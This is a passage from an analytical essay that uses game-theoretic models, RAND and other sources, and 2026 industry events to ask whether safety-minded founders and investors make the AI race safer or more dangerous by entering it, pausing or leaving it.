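A founder can at least correct for the selection effects before entering. The correction starts from the average risk of the incumbents and asks how much of the founder's expected advantage is likely to be real. In symbols, the corrected risk is

r − w(r − r_E)

where r is the incumbents' average risk, r_E the founder's estimate of its own and w the share of the expected advantage that survives. If earlier careful entrants expected to be 15 points safer than their rivals and turned out to be 5 points safer, w would be one third.

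With an incumbents' average of 25% and an entrant that expects a risk of 10% and wins a third of the time, the correction changes how much harm the entrant can afford to do through its effect on the incumbents:

| Share of the expected advantage that is real | Entrant's corrected risk | Largest harmless rise in the incumbents' average risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 7.5 points |
| Half | 17.5% | 3.8 points |
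| One third | 20% | 2.5 points |
| None | 25% | 0 |

The same correction applies to lost time. If only half the advantage is real, the limit in the earlier example with a 60-month wait falls from 0.25 to 0.125 percentage points of risk per lost month. A founder who overestimates the company's caution may also overestimate its chance of winning, which would reduce the harmless rise further.

Nobody knows the true value of w. Only a handful of companies have entered the race for safety reasons, and no one has measured their risk in percentage points. A founder could instead look at evidence visible to outsiders, such as which early commitments those companies kept when that meant giving something up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened or qualified earlier promises, so a founder relying on similar promises should not assume they will all last. But both have also given up time or products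 for safety, and setting w to zero would mean ignoring that evidence.

The founder should then repeat the calculation on the assumption that every group with equally good reasons also enters. In the race with μ = 1.5, risk under that assumption rises to at least 36% instead of falling to 21%. Before deciding, the founder could also ask people who turned down the chance to start a similar company why they did so, since their reasons can't be learned by studying the existing developers.

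Too large a discount also does harm. The independent evaluator in the earlier example turned away about 3 of the 16 careful groups that wanted to enter, and each would have been safer than the incumbents. Keeping out such a group would be a loss in a race where its entry could lower the risk. Funders can judge the right discount better than founders can, because they hear the same claim from many groups and can compare it with what earlier groups did after being funded.

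## Whether the race would happen without the entrant

Founders who judge their own caution correctly can still be wrong about what would happen if they stayed out. The usual argument for careful entry is that someone less careful would build powerful AI anyway. Most of the calculations so far include this assumption, because the incumbents in them race with or without the entrant.

In an earlier illustration, a careful entrant that won a third of the time lowered the total risk from 25% to 20%. Suppose instead that there is no danger without a race, and that a race has a 60% chance of starting without the entrant and an 80% chance with it. Entry then raises the total risk from 15% to 16%. In this example, entry lowers the risk only if it raises the chance of a race by less than a quarter. If only half of the entrant's expected safety advantage is real, the limit falls to a ninth.

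An entrant can't do this kind of harm if a race is already certain. Whether it is certain depends on what the incumbents would do if nobody pressured them.

### Three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival races still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c.

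The table shows one country's expected points when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%:

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) | Coordination game (c = 40) | Restraint regardless (c = 40 or 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 74 | 44 | 44 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 26 | −4 | −4 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 | −20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In the coordination game, each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races, so both holding back and both racing are equilibria.

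A country that races while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 points here. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. In both games, racing remains the best response to a racing rival, because the rival has already created the danger. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter a player who expects to be beaten, for the same reason.

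The last column changes one of the model's assumptions, as Abraham and colleagues suggest later work might do. Each racing country now adds its own danger, so the loss is 40 points if one races and 80 if both do. A country with these payoffs holds back no matter what its rival does. A rival with the payoffs of the coordination game also holds back, but one with those of the prisoner's dilemma races alone.

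In the RAND model, one of the two countries always builds AGI, even if both hold back. So the claim that someone will build it anyway is true by assumption, but it doesn't follow that anyone will rush. A founder who wants to justify entry has to defend the stronger claim that someone would build it recklessly.

### What a third developer changes

The same numbers can represent three developers if a racing developer is four times as strong as one that holds back, the winner receives 100 points, and each loser receives 20.

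In the prisoner's dilemma, the incumbents race both before and after the entrant arrives, so entry doesn't start the race. Entry can still change who wins, how fast the field moves and how many projects could fail.

In the coordination game, two incumbents that trust each other hold back and expect 60 points each. Once an entrant races, an incumbent expects −7 points if both incumbents keep holding back and 16 if it races while the other holds back. Both incumbents end up racing, and each expects 7 points. The entrant's founders could then cite the incumbents' speed as proof that a race was inevitable.

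An entrant that intends to hold back can also break the safe equilibrium, because the incumbents may not trust it. With two developers, holding back is worth 16 points more than racing if the rival also holds back, and 24 points less if the rival races. Each developer therefore holds back only if it is at least 60% confident that the other will. With three developers, each needs to be about 79% confident in each rival, if it treats the rivals' choices as independent. If developers are 70% confident in each other, two would hold back, but adding a third would lead all of them to race.

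If the incumbents could verify that the entrant would hold back, they would need only about 63% confidence in each other. A careful entrant therefore does much less damage to a safe equilibrium if outsiders can check its restraint from the start.

If incumbents would hold back whether or not an entrant races, the entrant races alone and creates the danger its founders wanted to prevent.

### Which game the AI race resembles

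Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. They accept two premises of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. But a rival that expected this advantage might attack the project before it was finished. The winner could also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, or the few people who controlled it could take over the state. They conclude that even a selfish state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

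A state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In one example, the United States is about to build it and is 90% sure that it can control it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds. It would hold back if the chance that China would build superintelligence fell below 10%.

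A founder who wants to protect everyone needs a stronger case for entering, because a careless rival could succeed without causing a catastrophe. Suppose the founder's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's a 25% risk. Even if entering guaranteed that the founder would win, it would lower the overall risk only if the rival would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of building its system.

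In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the trust dilemma, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did, but their text clearly describes a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification "could be far from perfect". But the required confidence was 60% in the RAND example, so calling the race a coordination game doesn't show how easily restraint would survive.

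Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 points and mutual restraint is worth 3. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain control over everyone else. Rivals could, for example, steal its model or sabotage its data centres. If the rival holds back, racing is then no better than restraint.

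This result is weak because a state still gets 1 point for racing against a rival that races, and 0 for not racing. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters, but that order alone produces this problem. Their case depends more on the argument that a state can influence what its rival does. They write that "No actor is guaranteed to race" and warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. As evidence that no full race had begun by 2025, they cite low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of talent between labs and countries, and the many developers who released their models openly.

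An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple formula. Let W be the gain from winning safely, D the loss if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the chance of that happening. If nobody builds, nothing changes. A developer that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers to hold back too if

q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% makes the race a coordination game, and the threshold falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

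The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose to a rival, and the essay concludes that fear of losing can't turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing makes the safe equilibrium more fragile. If q is 20%, D is nine times W and losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer needs to be 44% confident that its rival will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident.

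Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring which game people are in from how they behave. Chess champions may play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but winning at chess gains them nothing. Similarly, companies that race may be wrong about what racing will bring them.

#### How the game changes as AGI gets closer

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries keep working, round after round, until one of them builds AGI. In each round without AGI, they earn something from the AI they already have. If both commit to a pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

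(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round if both hold back, and F is what it earns if it races alone.

The term in square brackets is 14 points under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint needs to yield only about 0.7 points more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint needs to yield 14 points more. Countries that would hold back while AGI is distant may therefore race once they think it is near.

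The condition is harder to meet in the AI industry, where a faster developer usually has better products to sell. If racing earns more than restraint in the meantime, C − F is negative, and mutual restraint requires an even greater fear of catastrophe than in the one-round game.

### The case that the race was already fixed

People who think the race would happen anyway can accept that many developers would prefer to hold back together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expects governments to recognise the military value of AGI at the same time as its dangers. Any agreement to hold back would then be unstable, because a country could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, adds that nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after an attack, whereas a country that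 kept its promise not to build AGI would have nothing to strike back with.

This case gets stronger as the number of developers grows. Restraint requires every capable developer to prefer it, because a single one that considers the risk small, or doesn't care about it, can start a race. If each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of preferring mutual restraint to racing alone, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Once one developer races, the others do best to race too, even if they fear a catastrophe much more than the first one does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this reasoning to countries in September 2026, when he said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

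This is a good reason to doubt that the world would have avoided a race. It is a weaker defence of any particular entrant, because a race that was bound to start could still have started later or with fewer developers. The defence also depends on when the entrant joined. DeepMind's founders had no established rival to point to, while a new developer in 2026 could name half a dozen. Each entrant makes it more plausible that the race would continue without the next one, so early entrants can't use today's race to show that they had no part in starting it.

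Bessent's argument also depends on a prediction about what China will do, which American behaviour may influence. If Chinese officials believe the United States won't pause, they have the same reason to continue.

### Exit as the reverse of entry

A developer that doubts its decision to enter can leave the race or pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. A pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", according to the essay, without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

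This reasoning, applied in reverse, implies that Anthropic's entry changed who was in front but did little to start or speed up the race. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other developers race with or without Anthropic. In a coordination game, an entrant can start a race that continues after the entrant leaves. In the example with a large danger, two incumbents that began racing because of an entrant would each get 20 points by continuing and −4 by holding back alone, so neither would stop first. A unilateral pause might therefore accomplish little today even if entry did a great deal of harm.

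In practice, leaving the race would also not fully undo the effects of entering it. Rivals would keep what they had learned from the company's work and could hire its staff. Investors who had seen it succeed would still be looking for another frontier developer to fund.

Yet a pause that others can verify may do more than Anthropic suggests. In the example with three developers, if one paused, each of the other two would need to be only 63% confident that the other would hold back, rather than 79%. If they were 70% confident, the pause would make both hold back. But they would probably be less confident than that if each could see the other racing.

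Favaro and Clark's essay contains elements of both games. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, as a player in a coordination game would. But the essay also says that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers in a coordination game mainly need evidence that the others have stopped, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

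The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, doesn't show which game the companies are in. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The letter calls for US government support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development, but not for a slowdown now. Players in either game would sign it, because in both they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The games differ only in what a developer would do if its rivals held back, which the letter doesn't cover.

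The distribution of signatures is slight evidence about the careful entrant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Anthropic's staff therefore seem more willing to call publicly for the ability to pace the frontier, but many of them might have signed just as readily at another lab.

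### What else the people and money could have done

Careful founders should compare entry with the best other use of their time and money. In the earlier illustration, entry lowers total risk by 5 points. The same people could achieve the same reduction by joining the more reckless incumbent and reducing its risk from 30% to 20%. Reducing it only to 25% would achieve half as much, but without adding a competitor.

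Insiders can achieve this only if their employer listens. If it doesn't, their other options include working for a government or building the verification tools that a pause would need. In a coordination game, these tools could be more useful than another careful developer. If two incumbents were each 55% confident that the other would hold back, evidence that raised that confidence to 65% would prevent a race between them.

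Some of Anthropic's staff have decided that their work would do more good, or at least less harm, elsewhere. According to Axios, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because he thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best.

A similar question applies to investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he feared AI and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", as he explained in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. One weakness of the plan is that an investor who loses a place in one funding round can back another AI company, so the industry as a whole may end up with more capital.

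Defenders of safety-minded investment in Anthropic reply that its founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists. If so, safety-minded investors did little to bring about the company's entry and mainly changed who receives the profits, which can pay for safety work. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, an employee who holds shares in the company argued that the good the money could do outweighed the conflict of interest. But shareholders also gain when the company grows faster, which makes them less reliable judges of whether it should slow down.

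### Entry as a signal

An investment can also influence other people by acting as an endorsement. One person invited to invest in Anthropic's first funding round later explained on the forum LessWrong that they had declined because they didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea for safety, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. They also suspected that the company had invited people known for their concern about AI partly to gain their implicit endorsement. This reason for declining holds even if other investors would have supplied the same amount, because an investment from a venture capitalist wouldn't be the same endorsement.

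When people who warn about AI enter the race, governments may conclude that the danger is manageable. Suppose a government considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good and puts the risk at 12%. By the August essay's formula, it would hold back if its rivals did. If seeing worried experts build AI lowered its estimate to 8%, it would prefer to race. No study has measured how much entry changes such estimates, and some officials may conclude instead that AI must be dangerous if even its builders fear it.

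Being at the frontier also affects how people receive a developer's later warnings. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* calls the company's June 2026 warning "politically fraught" because Anthropic was asking for brakes in a race in which it was a front-runner. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before, at a valuation near $1 trillion. If Chinese readers see a call for restraint as a commercial tactic, it does little to build the trust that a coordinated pause would need.

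A frontier developer can show governments capabilities that an outsider, such as a university, can only predict. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. Axios credits this disclosure with pushing the Trump administration, which had largely resisted AI regulation, into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The disclosure is a benefit of Anthropic's place at the frontier, but Anthropic had to build the dangerous model to make it.
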